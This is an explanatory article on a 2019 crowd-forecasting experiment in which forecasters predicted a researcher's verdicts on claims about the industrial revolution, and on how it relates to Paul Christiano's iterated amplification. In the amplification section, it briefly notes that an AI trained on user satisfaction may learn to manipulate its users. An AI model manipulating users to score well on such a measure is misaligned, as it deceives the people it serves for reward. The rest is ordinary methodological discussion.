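# Amplifying generalist research via forecasting: the 2019 crowd-prediction experiments

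## What were the forecasters asked to do, and why?

Generalist research means judging and combining claims from many fields without specialist knowledge of them. Grantmakers depend on it when they choose between causes that have little in common, as does anyone deciding how far to trust a long work of history. Few people do it well enough for others to act on their conclusions, and careful checking is slow, so they never have time to check every claim worth checking. In 2019 a small team tested a way to ease this shortage. They asked a group of people to predict what one trusted researcher would conclude about a set of questions, had her study a random selection of the questions, and paid the forecasters according to how accurate their predictions were.

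Jacob Lagerros, who wrote online as jacobjacob, led the team with Ben Goldhaber. They ran the trial on Foretold, a prediction website built by Ozzie Gooen. The researcher was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent writer known for her "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she tests a book by checking some of its claims. The team wanted her for her reputation and for her public record of ten or more such evaluations, from which forecasters could learn how she thinks. The team published two posts about the trial on LessWrong, a forum for writing on reasoning and AI, on 19 December 2019. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* covers the team's motives and worries, and *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* covers the set-up and results. Van Nostrand pointed her readers to both in a short note, *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks*, where she described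 the work as running prediction markets on her spot checks.

The team had in mind the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Leaders of its organisations, surveyed in 2018 and 2019, expected generalist research to be among the skills they would most need over the following five years. Forecasting seemed an efficient way to get more of it, because a computer can score and average forecasts. The team argued in Part 1 that a grantmaker can combine a hundred predictions in a moment, whereas twenty written reports take days to read and may not even address the same question.

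A second reason to have people forecast a trusted person's verdict was that it widened the range of possible questions. Forecasting tournaments normally need questions that a later event will settle beyond dispute, which rules out much of what people want to know. For example, no event will ever settle one of the claims in the trial, that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. But a trusted person can study the claim and give a verdict, and other people can forecast that verdict. The drawback is that the forecasts are only as good as that person's judgment.

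### From ten claims to eight verdicts

Van Nostrand was the evaluator, whose conclusions the forecasters had to predict. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of technological change and industrial development in Western Europe since 1750, and added one about the reliability of the book as a whole. Each claim received a weight from 1 to 10 for its importance to the book's thesis, and the team was curious whether forecasters would work harder on claims with higher weights. Van Nostrand then spent about three minutes on each claim and entered a first estimate, her prior, before doing any research.

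Nineteen forecasters took part in the main round, recruited from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. The list drew on effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. Some forecasters were about as skilled as "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in large forecasting tournaments, while others had less practice but were comfortable with numbers. A comparison group of online crowdworkers took part later, on different terms. The forecasters had a few weeks to predict what Van Nostrand would say about each claim after about 45 minutes of research. Their own beliefs about British law mattered only insofar as they helped predict hers. For each claim, they could see her prior and the current aggregate, which is the plain average of the forecasters' distributions. They also wrote comments giving their reasons and sources.

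The team wanted Van Nostrand to have the useful research in those comments without learning what the crowd thought, so they compiled the comments into a briefing and removed every probability and general opinion. For example, one forecaster had judged the legal-climate claim more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the arbitrary power of the monarch and gentry and strengthened the merchants, which probably made government friendlier to trade. The briefing kept the part about the two upheavals and the merchants but left out the forecaster's verdict and the inference about government.

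Van Nostrand then numbered the ten claims and used Google's random number generator to choose eight. She had six hours to evaluate them, or 45 minutes per claim, though she spent less on questions whose answers soon became obvious. For each claim, she entered a resolution, the distribution the team would use to score the forecasts. She saw the full comments and predictions only after entering her resolutions. She was allowed to change them at that point but didn't.

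A weakness of this design is that the evaluator's briefing left out the forecasters' conclusions but included the evidence they had chosen. If they had all found the Glorious Revolution and missed an inconvenient fact about French courts, she would have started with the same one-sided evidence. Her verdict would then have moved closer to their forecasts for reasons unrelated to how well they understood her. The team acknowledged the danger of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and proposed a later test in which the evaluator would not see the comments.

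Afterwards the team checked the reliability of the evaluator, Van Nostrand. She drew two of the eight claims at random and spent another three hours on each. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and entered new resolutions, to test whether she turned her beliefs into numbers the same way twice. The team found her highly consistent and reliable. This is reassuring about noise in her judgments but much less so about bias, because a slant in how she reads economic history would most likely persist through both checks.

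In Part 2, Lagerros and his colleagues called their work an "exploration" rather than a rigorous study. They explained that they had tested several ideas at once and made some decisions as they went along, hoping to find out quickly what was worth doing properly. They published all the data to guard against selective reporting.

### Why a distribution and not a number

Van Nostrand and the forecasters expressed their beliefs as curves over the range from 0% to 100%, whereas forecasters in most tournaments give a single number, such as a 70% chance that a certain team will win. They used curves because a person with unlimited time might arrive at the right degree of confidence in a claim, but a person with three minutes, or even 45, has to be unsure how confident to be. Van Nostrand's curve normally showed where she expected her average confidence in the claim to lie after ten more hours of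 research.

As an invented example, her curve for the legal-climate claim might stretch from 40% to 90% after three minutes, which would mean that she leans towards believing it but that ten hours of reading could change her view a lot. After 45 minutes it might have narrowed to between 65% and 80%. A forecaster who sees the first curve has to predict both the middle and the width of the second. Somebody who thought she would either find solid support in the legal history or give up on the comparison as too vague could draw a curve with two humps, one high and one near 50%, which a single number cannot express. On a numerical question, such as the average French wage as a percentage of the British wage before the industrial revolution, the same scale could represent the quantity itself.

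The forecasters were therefore predicting a prediction, which was hard to explain. When a reader asked whether the target was Van Nostrand's distribution or its mean, one of the organisers admitted that the distinction had been "rather confusing". Drawing the curves was also hard for both the evaluator and the forecasters, because people do not think in curves and lose some of what they believe when they express it as one. For later rounds, the team wanted to give Van Nostrand a "distribution buddy" to interview her about her beliefs and work out a curve that fitted them.

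### How the payment worked

Each forecaster received a fixed fee and a larger bonus that depended on how far their score beat the aggregate's. The score was a version of the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and the score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

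A yes/no version shows the incentive. Suppose Van Nostrand will simply rule the legal-climate claim true or false, the aggregate stands at 60% for true, and one forecaster believes the right figure is 80%. With logarithms to base 2, a report of 80% gains log₂(0.8/0.6) = 0.42 over the aggregate if she rules it true. If she rules it false, the forecaster had given that outcome 20% and the aggregate had given it 40%, so the result is log₂(0.2/0.4), a loss of 1.00. By the forecaster's own lights the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.13. Other reports do worse:

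| Reported chance of "true" | Result if true | Result if false | Expected gain, for a forecaster who believes 80% | Expected gain if she judges one claim in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copies the aggregate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.22 | −0.42 | +0.09 | +0.009 |
| 80% | +0.42 | −1.00 | +0.13 | +0.013 |
| 90% | +0.58 | −2.00 | +0.07 | +0.007 |
| 95% | +0.66 | −3.00 | −0.07 | −0.007 |

This holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The aggregate's score is subtracted from the total, but as long as the aggregate is fixed beforehand, the forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so the best report is still *p*. The importance weights make a claim count for more, but they don't change the best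 report either. The team used natural logarithms, which multiply every figure in the table by 0.69 and change nothing else.

The same principle applies when forecasters submit curves instead of yes/no answers, and the scoring is just as harsh. A forecaster who puts all their probability between 70% and 80% scores terribly if Van Nostrand settles on 50%. Forecasters can avoid this by averaging their curve with a flat one that covers the whole range, which gives every outcome a non-negligible probability. The team noted afterwards that doing so would have improved the forecasts.

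The whole scheme depends on the idea in the table's last column. Forecasters did not know which claims Van Nostrand would draw, so they had reason to do their best on all of them. If she judges only a tenth of the claims, every expected gain falls to a tenth of its size, but reporting 80% still gives the highest one. The team concluded that the chance of judging a claim could be set as low as they liked, and that her time would no longer limit how many questions the method could handle.

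If only one claim in ten is judged, forecasters still have reason to be honest, but they may put in less effort. Their expected gain from a forecast falls from 0.13 to 0.013, so they have a tenth of the incentive to spend an evening researching British legal history. The team accepted that rewards would have to rise in proportion, which means a prize ten times as large on each judged claim. At 45 minutes a claim, judging ten claims instead of a hundred would cut Van Nostrand's work from 75 hours to seven and a half, but the total prize money would stay the same. The team wrote that the bottleneck would then move to "prize money and competent forecasters". Van Nostrand judged eight claims in ten in the 2019 round, so it revealed little about how people behave when nine forecasts in ten will never be judged.

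### Objections to the incentives

Readers criticised the payment scheme in the comments under Part 1, and the organisers answered at length. One reader pointed out that traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, whereas these forecasters apparently could not. Forecasters might therefore make wild predictions and get paid for the occasional hit, or open fake accounts to drag the average down and then beat it.

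An organiser replied that the two systems are more alike than they look. If each forecaster earns the difference between their own score and the previous forecaster's, the tournament is equivalent to a market in which an automatic dealer sells shares that pay 1 if an outcome happens, at prices set by a formula. For the log score, the dealer's total takings are *C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*xᵢ*/*b*)), where *xᵢ* is the number of shares sold in outcome *i* and *b* sets the scale of the market. In the example, a trader who buys until the price of "true" has risen from 60% to 80% makes *b* ln(0.8/0.6) if the claim is true and loses *b* ln 2 if it is false. Apart from the unit, these match the 0.42 and 1.00 in the table.

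The trader, however, pays for the shares in advance, while in a tournament someone has to collect the 1.00 from the losing forecaster afterwards. If losses are forgiven, the honest report of 80% has an expected gain of 0.33 and a report of 100% has an expected gain of 0.59, so the reader was right that exaggeration would raise a forecaster's expected gain. Subtracting losses on some claims from winnings on others restores much of the incentive to report honestly, but not for a forecaster whose total is already below zero.

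The organisers largely accepted this point. One of them wrote that a fixed fee plus a bonus works when the people running the trial can choose who takes part, and that in this round they trusted the participants and saw no obvious fake accounts. An open version would need another safeguard, perhaps requiring newcomers to earn a certain level of trust through good forecasts before they received any money. The organiser added that the biggest winners had generally been those who gave thoughtful distributions. This is an insider's impression of a small group, so it offers some reassurance about this round but very little about a public one.

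The same reader worried that forecasters would be lazy. The log score caps what they can win, so careful work may pay barely more than a guess, and anyone who expects to make money from random answers will supply them. The table shows a milder version of this problem. Copying the aggregate takes no effort, risks nothing and keeps the fee, while real work that justifies a move from 60% to 80% earns an expected 0.13. Forecasters started by copying the aggregate often enough that the team added a shorthand to Foretold for blending it with one's own curve. The organisers replied that a proper scoring rule deals with one part of a person's motives in a simplified model, and that people also care about things like their reputation. They thought the system "decently aligned" compared with the alternatives.

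The team also recognized that the scoring rule discouraged sharing information, because forecasters earned money by beating the aggregate and anyone who shared a good source helped the competition. Suppose the forecaster in the example posts the evidence behind the 80%, and the others move the aggregate from 60% to 75% before the forecaster's own report is scored against it. The expected gain drops from 0.13 to 0.01. The rule also encourages people to duplicate research, and it is awkward for colleagues or friends who would normally help one another. Several forecasters still wrote detailed comments, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would read them, but they explained their own reasoning without discussing one another's. The team was working on a scoring rule that would reward helpfulness. It also considered paying for comments directly, for instance by showing a comment to a random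 half of the forecasters and rewarding its writer according to how much better that half did.

Another objection is that forecasters earned their bonus for matching Van Nostrand's judgment. A forecaster who knew a decisive but obscure fact about continental courts could profit from it only if Van Nostrand was likely to find it in her 45 minutes or accept it from the briefing. A forecaster who thought Van Nostrand was systematically biased would do best to predict the bias and keep quiet about it. The team suggested that later rounds also ask forecasters for their own beliefs, because someone who predicts her accurately and still disagrees with her may well know something she doesn't.

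The prizes were too small and the scoring too severe, and the team doubled the payments after seeing the results. The increase came too late to influence any forecasts, so they reflect the original terms. Money may not have been the main motive. The team noted that forecasters chose questions mostly by which they found interesting, then by which paid more, and less by which answers would be most valuable to the experimenters. Curiosity could motivate much of the work with ten claims about the industrial revolution and nineteen volunteers who liked forecasting, but a list of several hundred claims would include many that interest nobody.

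## How accurate were the forecasts, and what did they cost?

The 19 network-adjacent forecasters came much closer to Van Nostrand's conclusions than the priors she formed in her first three minutes. Their aggregate had an average log score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect, as the team reported in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Her priors averaged about −4, and the online crowdworkers' aggregate was barely better. The team compared −0.5 to giving 70% to an event that then happens, and −4 to giving it about 5%. The comparison is loose because the forecasts were curves rather than single probabilities.

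The percentages fit base-2 logarithms, in which a 70% forecast scores −0.51 and a 5% forecast scores −4.3. The team scored forecasts with natural logarithms, which would give −0.36 and −3.0. If the reported averages also use natural logarithms, they correspond to roughly 61% and 2%. The groups rank the same way in either base, and the calculations below use base 2.

One very bad forecast can outweigh many good ones in an average log score. Seven claims at −1 and one at −25 average −4, the same as eight claims at −4. The team's chart of individual claims is useful because it shows how the scores were distributed. The network-adjacent forecasters beat the crowdworkers on every claim, and both groups found the same claims hard. A claim's difficulty had no visible connection with its importance weight.

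The team also plotted how each group's average score changed during the trial, with 95% confidence intervals to show the uncertainty from having so few claims. The two groups' intervals overlapped for 80–90% of the timeline, but this is weak evidence against a difference. Both lines start from the same priors, so the intervals have to overlap at first, and they are wide partly because some claims are harder than others. Since both groups forecast the same claims, comparing them claim by claim makes more sense. If the groups were equally good, the network-adjacent forecasters would do better on all eight claims by chance once in 256 times. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the claims as independent tests when the same few people forecast them all.

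### The crowdworkers' handicaps

The difference between the groups is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The crowdworkers took part only in a slightly modified rerun after the main round. The team paid them about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three, and as far as it knew they had never forecast before. They did not know that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would judge them, so they had no reason to look up her earlier spot checks. They also put in less effort. None drew custom or multi-humped curves, which protect a forecaster against large losses. The team attributed this to the limited time their pay covered and the difficulty of the task.

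Any of these handicaps could explain a poor score. To test whether the network-adjacent forecasters were better judges of historical claims, the team would have had to give both groups the same information, time and software training.

### Knowledge or caution?

The aggregate could have improved from −4 to −0.5 even if the forecasters knew nothing about the industrial revolution. If Van Nostrand's hasty priors were far too narrow, spreading the same belief over a wider range would have scored much better.

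*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* also supports this, saying that mixing in a flat curve would have helped. But neither post gives the score of a completely flat curve, which reflects no knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much the forecasters knew.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Foretold's scoring software, described in Foretold's *Prediction Analysis Library*, compares a forecast with a resolution of a similar type, which here means one curve with another. The posts call the rule only "a version of the logarithmic scoring rule". A standard version for comparing two curves, which gives 0 for a perfect match, is

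score = −Σ *rᵢ* log₂(*rᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

where *rᵢ* is the probability that the resolution puts on part *i* of the scale and *qᵢ* is the probability that the forecast puts there. Divide the scale from 0% to 100% into five equal bins, and suppose that Van Nostrand's resolution gives them 5%, 15%, 35%, 30% and 15%. Suppose also that her prior had put 95% in the top bin and 4.3%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.1% in the bins below it. These numbers are invented, and the table is an illustration, not a recalculation of the trial:

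| Forecast | Score if her resolution is broad, as above | Score if her resolution lies wholly between 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Her overconfident prior | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| Average of that prior and a flat curve | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Flat curve | −0.23 | −2.3 |
| 70% between 60% and 80%, the rest spread evenly | −0.7 | −0.5 |

A flat curve scores better than the real crowd's average of −0.5 when the resolution is broad, and diluting the bad prior is enough to make up most of the difference. When the resolution is narrow, a forecaster can't rely on caution alone and needs to know roughly what the evaluator will conclude.

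The result therefore depends on how wide her curves were. If she spreads her belief evenly over a fraction *w* of the scale, a flat forecast scores log₂ *w*. This matches the crowd's −0.5 when her resolution covers about 71% of the scale. If her resolution runs only from 65% to 80%, a flat forecast scores −2.7. It would be surprising if 45 minutes of research had left her with a range as wide as 71% on most claims, so the forecasters probably knew something about what she would conclude. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from that knowledge, but the team published its data, so anyone could check by scoring a flat curve against the eight resolutions.

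Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The team measured each new forecast by how much of the remaining distance to 0 it closed. Moves from −4 to −2 and from −2 to −1 both count as 50%. This kept later forecasts from looking weak just because there was less left to gain. Lagerros and his colleagues offered three possible explanations. The first person to forecast on most claims was also one of the best in the trial. Averaging two or three curves may already have added most of the uncertainty that the prior lacked. Later forecasters could also see the prior and the aggregate, and may have stayed close to both.

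The team left these explanations for future experiments to test. If the benefit came from one talented forecaster, an organiser could hire that person and do without most of the others. If it came from wider curves, an organiser could use a formula to widen the prior for free.

### Two unsuccessful pilots

The team had already tried the method in two smaller pilots, using books about the end of the Roman Empire. Van Nostrand wrote up both on her blog, Aceso Under Glass. *Epistemic Spot Check The Fate of Rome Kyle Harper* (2019) describes the August pilot, which used Harper's argument that climate change and disease brought Rome down. She read the forecasters' justifications for some of the questions. *Epistemic Spot Checks The Fall of Rome* (2019), published in October, covers Bryan Ward-Perkins's more military explanation. She spent 10 to 45 minutes on each question in that pilot.

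The aggregate was "quite poor" at predicting her evaluations in both pilots. The team described them as practice runs for catching easy mistakes, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort of the main round. More effort may well explain the main round's better result. But that explanation fits poorly with the finding that the first two forecasts supplied most of the value, because even a small pilot should have been able to collect two forecasts per claim. Perhaps the main round had better early forecasters, or people had learned by then to draw wider curves. The method predicted her evaluations well in one of its first three trials.

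### What the forecasts cost

The team set out to learn whether forecasters could predict Van Nostrand at all, and estimated the cost afterwards. Its benefit/cost ratio divides the information the forecasters supplied, as a share of hers, by their cost, as a share of hers. A ratio above 1 would mean that a dollar spent on forecasters bought more information than a dollar spent on her. For the network-adjacent forecasters, Part 1 gives the ratio as 73% in one place and 72% in another. Their estimated cost was 120% of hers, which implies that they supplied about 87% as much information as she did.

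The team measured information by treating the mean of the evaluator's resolution as the true answer to each claim. It then compared how well three curves predicted that answer: her prior, the forecasters' final aggregate and her own resolution. The forecasters' contribution was the gain from prior to aggregate as a share of the gain from prior to resolution, with important claims counting for more. The notebook *Amplification effectiveness* (2019) contains the calculation.

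One reader objected that this measure could penalise forecasters for doing what the team had asked. They were supposed to reproduce her whole curve, but they would score better by putting all their probability at its middle. An organiser answered that her curve was itself an estimate of some correct value, so it was reasonable to measure how close everyone came to that value. He added that he did not consider the cost-effectiveness figure very important.

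The measure also does little to separate knowledge from caution. In the five-bin illustration, the mean of her broad resolution is 57%. Her prior gave the bin containing that value 0.5%, her resolution gave it 35%, and a flat curve would give it 20%. The flat curve would therefore gain log₂(20/0.5), or 5.3 bits, compared with her log₂(35/0.5), or 6.1 bits, so it would supply 87% of her information without containing any knowledge. The example shows that a high share can come entirely from correcting an overconfident prior, though its match with the real figure is a coincidence.

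The crowdworkers' share of the information was negative, even though their average log score was slightly better than that of her priors. The team was unsure why, but thought the crowdworkers' curves were further off than her priors on the mean of her resolution and sometimes fit the whole resolution better, because averaging the curves added uncertainty. This can happen. Against the same broad resolution, for example, a prior that gives the five bins 0.1%, 0.1%, 10%, 10% and 79.8% scores −2.1. A crowd forecast that gives the first four bins 5% each and the last 80% scores better, at −1.6, because it avoids the near-zero probabilities. But its measured value is negative because it gives the bin containing the mean only 5%, half as much as the prior did.

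Another reader argued that information cannot have negative value, because if the crowdworkers were reliably wrong, one could move her prior in the opposite direction. An organiser thought this might work, "but barely so". Some poor predictors in finance are systematically wrong for known reasons, but the team knew of no such reason for the crowdworkers. Showing a pattern in their errors would also take far more than eight claims.

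The reported cost ratio of 120% also needs explaining. An organiser, citing a survey of participants, told a reader that forecasters had spent an average of about 30 minutes on each claim, with a 90% range of 10 to 70 minutes. If all nineteen had worked on every claim, they would have spent 570 minutes per claim, nearly thirteen times the researcher's 45. At her hourly rate, a ratio of 120% would cover only 54 minutes.

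The estimate measured opportunity cost, or what people's time was worth in other uses, including its value to charitable causes. If every forecaster answered every claim, an hour of their time would have to be worth less than a tenth of an hour of the researcher's to produce the ratio. That seems unlikely for a group that included forecasters as good as superforecasters, especially since an organiser described her time as "rather inexpensive". More likely, many forecasters skipped many claims, and the team also valued the forecasters' time somewhat below hers. The 120% figure is therefore sensitive to how people's time is valued.

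The team also left out the time it spent designing the trial, recruiting forecasters, explaining the scoring and editing the comments for her briefing. Including those hours would push the ratio below 72%. Some of this work would not need repeating in a second round, but writing clear questions takes time in every round.

The strongest case for the method is at a larger scale, where the evaluator judges only a fraction of the claims. Set her cost for one claim at 1. The crowd forecasts every claim and she judges a tenth of them, so each claim costs the crowd's share plus 0.1:

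| Crowd's cost per claim | Cost per claim with a tenth judged | Cost of asking her every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, as in the trial | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

At the trial's prices, the crowd alone costs more than Van Nostrand, so judging fewer claims can't make the method cheaper than asking her. To save money, an organiser needs cheaper forecasts or a more expensive evaluator. If the evaluator's time were worth ten times as much as hers, the same crowd would cost 0.12 times as much per claim as the evaluator, and the total would be 0.22 times as much. An organiser had this in mind when he wrote that the set-up might matter more for other people whose time they wanted to save.

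The team had other reasons to accept a ratio below 1. Forecasters can work at the same time, so a crowd can get through hundreds of claims in a month, which one researcher can't do at any price. Less accurate forecasts could also be worth buying if they were cheap enough, and the team gave the example of getting 10% of the value for 1% of the cost. The trial's forecasts cost far more than that, but the team hadn't tried to keep costs down.

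### How far to trust the verdicts

All these scores measure agreement with Van Nostrand, and her consistency checks could not rule out a bias in her verdicts. The team acknowledged that people often trust an evaluator because they have long been familiar with her writing, which is hard to convey to outsiders. For later trials, it considered using several evaluators, publishing more of their reasoning, and scoring them on how well they predicted their own judgments after more research.

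A more specific problem is that the forecasters supplied evidence for her briefing. The team had removed their opinions, but she reported informally that their work had saved her up to an hour on some questions. Each claim was budgeted 45 minutes, so notes that saved that much time probably supplied much of the evidence for her verdict. The more useful the notes were, the less independent her verdict was of the people predicting it. This could also have exaggerated the gap between the groups, because the crowdworkers joined after the main round and could not influence her. The team proposed a test without the comments and wanted to use questions with known answers for it.

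Even without the briefing, she and the forecasters might have made the same mistakes. A reader suggested that people close to effective altruism might reject conventional wisdom too readily on certain topics. If Van Nostrand shared that tendency, the shared bias would help those forecasters predict her judgments and make the crowdworkers look worse than they were. The reader guessed that this explained only a small part of the result. An organiser replied that he was "very nervous" about claiming to reach the truth and hoped only to get closer to it than most other methods do. He compared the problem to an ancient Egyptian trying to see that the popular religion was false. Some of the forecasters had little connection with effective altruism, which limits how much bias the group could have shared.

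How much shared bias matters depends on what the forecasts are for. A grantmaker who wants to apply her own judgment to more proposals may accept a crowd that reproduces her blind spots. Shared bias should concern someone who wants to know whether British law really favoured industry, and the trial did not check that independently.

The main result rests on eight claims from one book, and the team wrote that no single finding was "highly robust". High average accuracy could also hide failures on the few questions that matter most. The team gave the example of a crowd that predicts a venture capitalist's decisions by always answering "no investment". The crowd could be right 99 times out of 100 and still miss the one company that would have earned more than the rest of the portfolio.

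## Is this amplification in Paul Christiano's sense, or ordinary delegation?

Lagerros and his colleagues called their method "amplification" because it resembled iterated amplification, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's scheme for training AI. The name was provisional, and in the comments under *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Gooen said he was "really not sure what word is best". But the name implies an ambitious goal, because Christiano's scheme aims at judgments better than any one person could reach. A crowd that reproduces a researcher's verdicts slightly less well than she would, and at slightly higher cost, falls well short of that goal.

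### Where the idea came from

The random draw comes from what Christiano called a "human in the counterfactual loop". A machine might make thousands of decisions that a person ought to approve, such as which assets to buy, but that the person has no time to review. Before each decision, there is a small random chance, perhaps 1 in 100,000, that the machine consults the person. Whether or not it does, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Because consultations are rare, the person can spend days on each one, and the machine learns to predict careful judgments instead of hurried ones.

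The coin flips also help estimate the machine's accuracy. If the machine can't predict them, the decisions the person reviews are a fair sample of all its decisions, so its accuracy on them is a good guide to its accuracy on the rest. Van Nostrand's random draw served the same purpose for the forecasts. Christiano thought the consultations could become very rare but not disappear, because a person consulted too rarely forgets how to do the job, and the predictor needs some examples to learn from.

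Moderating internet forums was an early proposed use. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested letting people bet on what trusted moderators would decide about each comment if they reviewed it. In 2016 Christiano suggested training a model to predict the moderators' decisions, mainly from readers' votes. Wei Dai's *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) compared the two and proposed a mixture in which the model would set the opening odds, people would bet against it where they thought it was wrong, and the moderators would review the comments that caused the most disagreement.

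Christiano replied that a model could be one of the bettors, which made his proposal a special case of Buterin's. He saw no theoretical minimum to the number of comments moderators would have to review. He gave a weaker answer to a reader who worried that people who could influence the moderators would bet on the moderators' decisions. The 2019 trial had a mild version of this problem, because the forecasters' comments went into Van Nostrand's briefing.

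Gooen generalised the idea in 2018 under the name "prediction-augmented evaluation systems". In his main example, a reviewer called Samantha is very good at scoring research papers from 1 to 10, but there are far too many for her to review. Other people get a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten of them, chosen at random. If she used to spend four hours on each paper, she can now spend 40 on each of the ten, for the same total of 400 hours. People are therefore predicting the result of a much more thorough review than she could have given every paper. A day after Gooen's post, the economist Robin Hanson independently suggested something similar for science. People would trade on how historians would rate a paper in 30 years' time, and each paper would have a small chance of getting that review.

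In 2018, Gooen distinguished the benefit of "scaling", which meant extending Samantha's judgment to papers she never reads, from that of "amplification", which meant making her own reviews faster or better, for example by letting her read the predictors' arguments. He expected scaling to matter much more, especially at first. By these definitions, the forecasts in the 2019 trial were scaling, and only the briefing was amplification.

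### How iterated amplification works

Training an AI system requires a way to tell how well it is doing. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that nobody can quickly check an economic policy or the design of a transit system. Training on an easier measure, such as whether users report being satisfied, may teach the system to manipulate its users.

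Their alternative begins with a person and an untrained model. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, sends each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. Giving the person these assistants is the amplification step. In the distillation step, the researchers train the model to predict the answers that the person and the copies reach together. At first the copies' answers are nonsense and the person is effectively working alone, so the model learns to answer only questions that are easy for a person. The person can then hand those questions to the copies and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as a person answering questions with access to model *M*, and describes the method as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

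In one of the 2018 paper's test problems, the model is given a permutation of 64 numbers, which works like a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards, and has to work out where a card ends up after as many as 64 shuffles. Suppose the person can follow only one shuffle, and the model learns to do the same. The person can then answer a two-shuffle question by asking one copy of the model where the card goes first and another where a card in that position goes next. Once the model has learned to answer two-shuffle questions, the person can split four-shuffle questions the same way, then eight-shuffle questions. After six rounds the model can handle 64 shuffles, and the person never has to do more than ask two questions and pass on an answer.

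*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes the product of each distillation as faster but "slightly weaker" than the system it copies. For the model to keep improving, the assistants have to add more capability in each round than distillation loses.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the scheme on five puzzles of this sort, with a program standing in for the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training took tens of millions of solved questions. But the researchers acknowledged that puzzles with a ready-made way of splitting them could not show whether people can usefully split interesting real-world questions.

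### How much of it the trial contained

| Iterated amplification | The 2019 trial |
|---|---|
| A person's judgment sets the standard | Van Nostrand's judgment set the standard |
| Assistants answer the parts of a question for that person | Forecasters supplied evidence about whole claims |
| A model learns to predict the assisted person's answers | Forecasters predicted her resolutions from her prior and her earlier work |
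| The improved model assists the person in the next round | There was no next round |

The forecasters did something like distillation when they quickly imitated a slower judge, and Van Nostrand's use of their notes resembled one step of amplification. She read their evidence before deciding, so they were predicting a judge they had assisted, just as *M* learns to predict Amp(*M*) in Christiano's scheme. Showing her the evidence contaminated the trial as a test of forecasting, but it also made the trial more like iterated amplification.

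The trial is most informative about distillation. The team estimated that the forecasters supplied about 87% as much information as Van Nostrand, so people may be able to imitate a careful judge without losing much, though some of that figure may reflect caution rather than knowledge. The trial is weak evidence of how well a model would learn the same task, because the forecasters had spent their lives guessing what other people think and needed no training on her verdicts about the book.

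The trial could not measure what amplification added, because it didn't compare her verdicts with the notes to her verdicts without them. She said the notes saved her time, but this doesn't show that her conclusions improved. The size of the improvement matters a great deal over several rounds. If each round of copying kept 87% of the information and the assistants added nothing, half would be left after five rounds. To break even, the assistants would have to improve each verdict by about 15%. These figures are only illustrative, since a single round can't show whether errors build up.

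The trial also did not test whether people can split real questions into useful parts, which the 2018 paper had left open. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that was testing Christiano's ideas, shows what such a test might look like. In its example, workers each get 15 minutes for a short task, and an algorithm combines their answers into a solution to a large problem, such as how to invest $100,000 for the most social good. In the 2019 trial, each forecaster took on the whole claim, though one could have researched British property law while another researched French courts. A reader suggested assigning the parts separately. An organiser hoped that people would divide the work themselves, perhaps by technique, with some building mathematical models and others correcting the extremes of the curves.

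The team didn't present the trial as a test of Christiano's theory. Part 1 describes its aim as practical and short-term, and leaves theoretical insight to possible follow-ups.

### Would hiring people do as well?

One reader asked what made the method amplification "in more than a trivial sense". A researcher with 100 questions could instead hire ten people, give each of them ten questions, and pay them according to how valuable she found their work. This would also let her cover more ground, as hiring people always does. The reader thought it might work better than forecasting, because evaluating research is usually much easier than doing it. The researcher could reward a clear explanation, or good work on a question she never studied herself. She could also reward an employee for pointing out her biases, whereas a forecaster who notices a bias earns more by predicting it.

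Another commenter replied that "amplification" fits if a scheme is clearly more efficient and its costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of questions. A group that could check 100 claims as well as the researcher but ten times as fast, and then do the same for 1,000, would qualify. Hiring junior researchers might not, because a growing staff eventually needs a personnel department and performance reviews. This test is sensible, but the 2019 trial doesn't pass it. The forecasters cost more than Van Nostrand and supplied less information, and eleven claims are too few to show how costs would grow at 1,000. A forecasting platform also has overheads that grow, such as writing clear questions.

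Gooen thought the forecasters would benefit from seeing the aggregate and from competing with one another. The trial provides little evidence for this. Every forecaster could see the aggregate, so there was no comparison group. Most of the improvement also came from the first two forecasts on each claim, when there were few other forecasts to learn from.

His other argument was that forecasts produce statistics on accuracy and calibration, meaning whether things a forecaster calls 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time. This is a real advantage over written reports. But the reader had already pointed out that an employer can ask her staff for probability distributions and save time by grading only a random sample of their work, so ordinary delegation can include both. Eight verdicts are also far too few to establish anyone's calibration.

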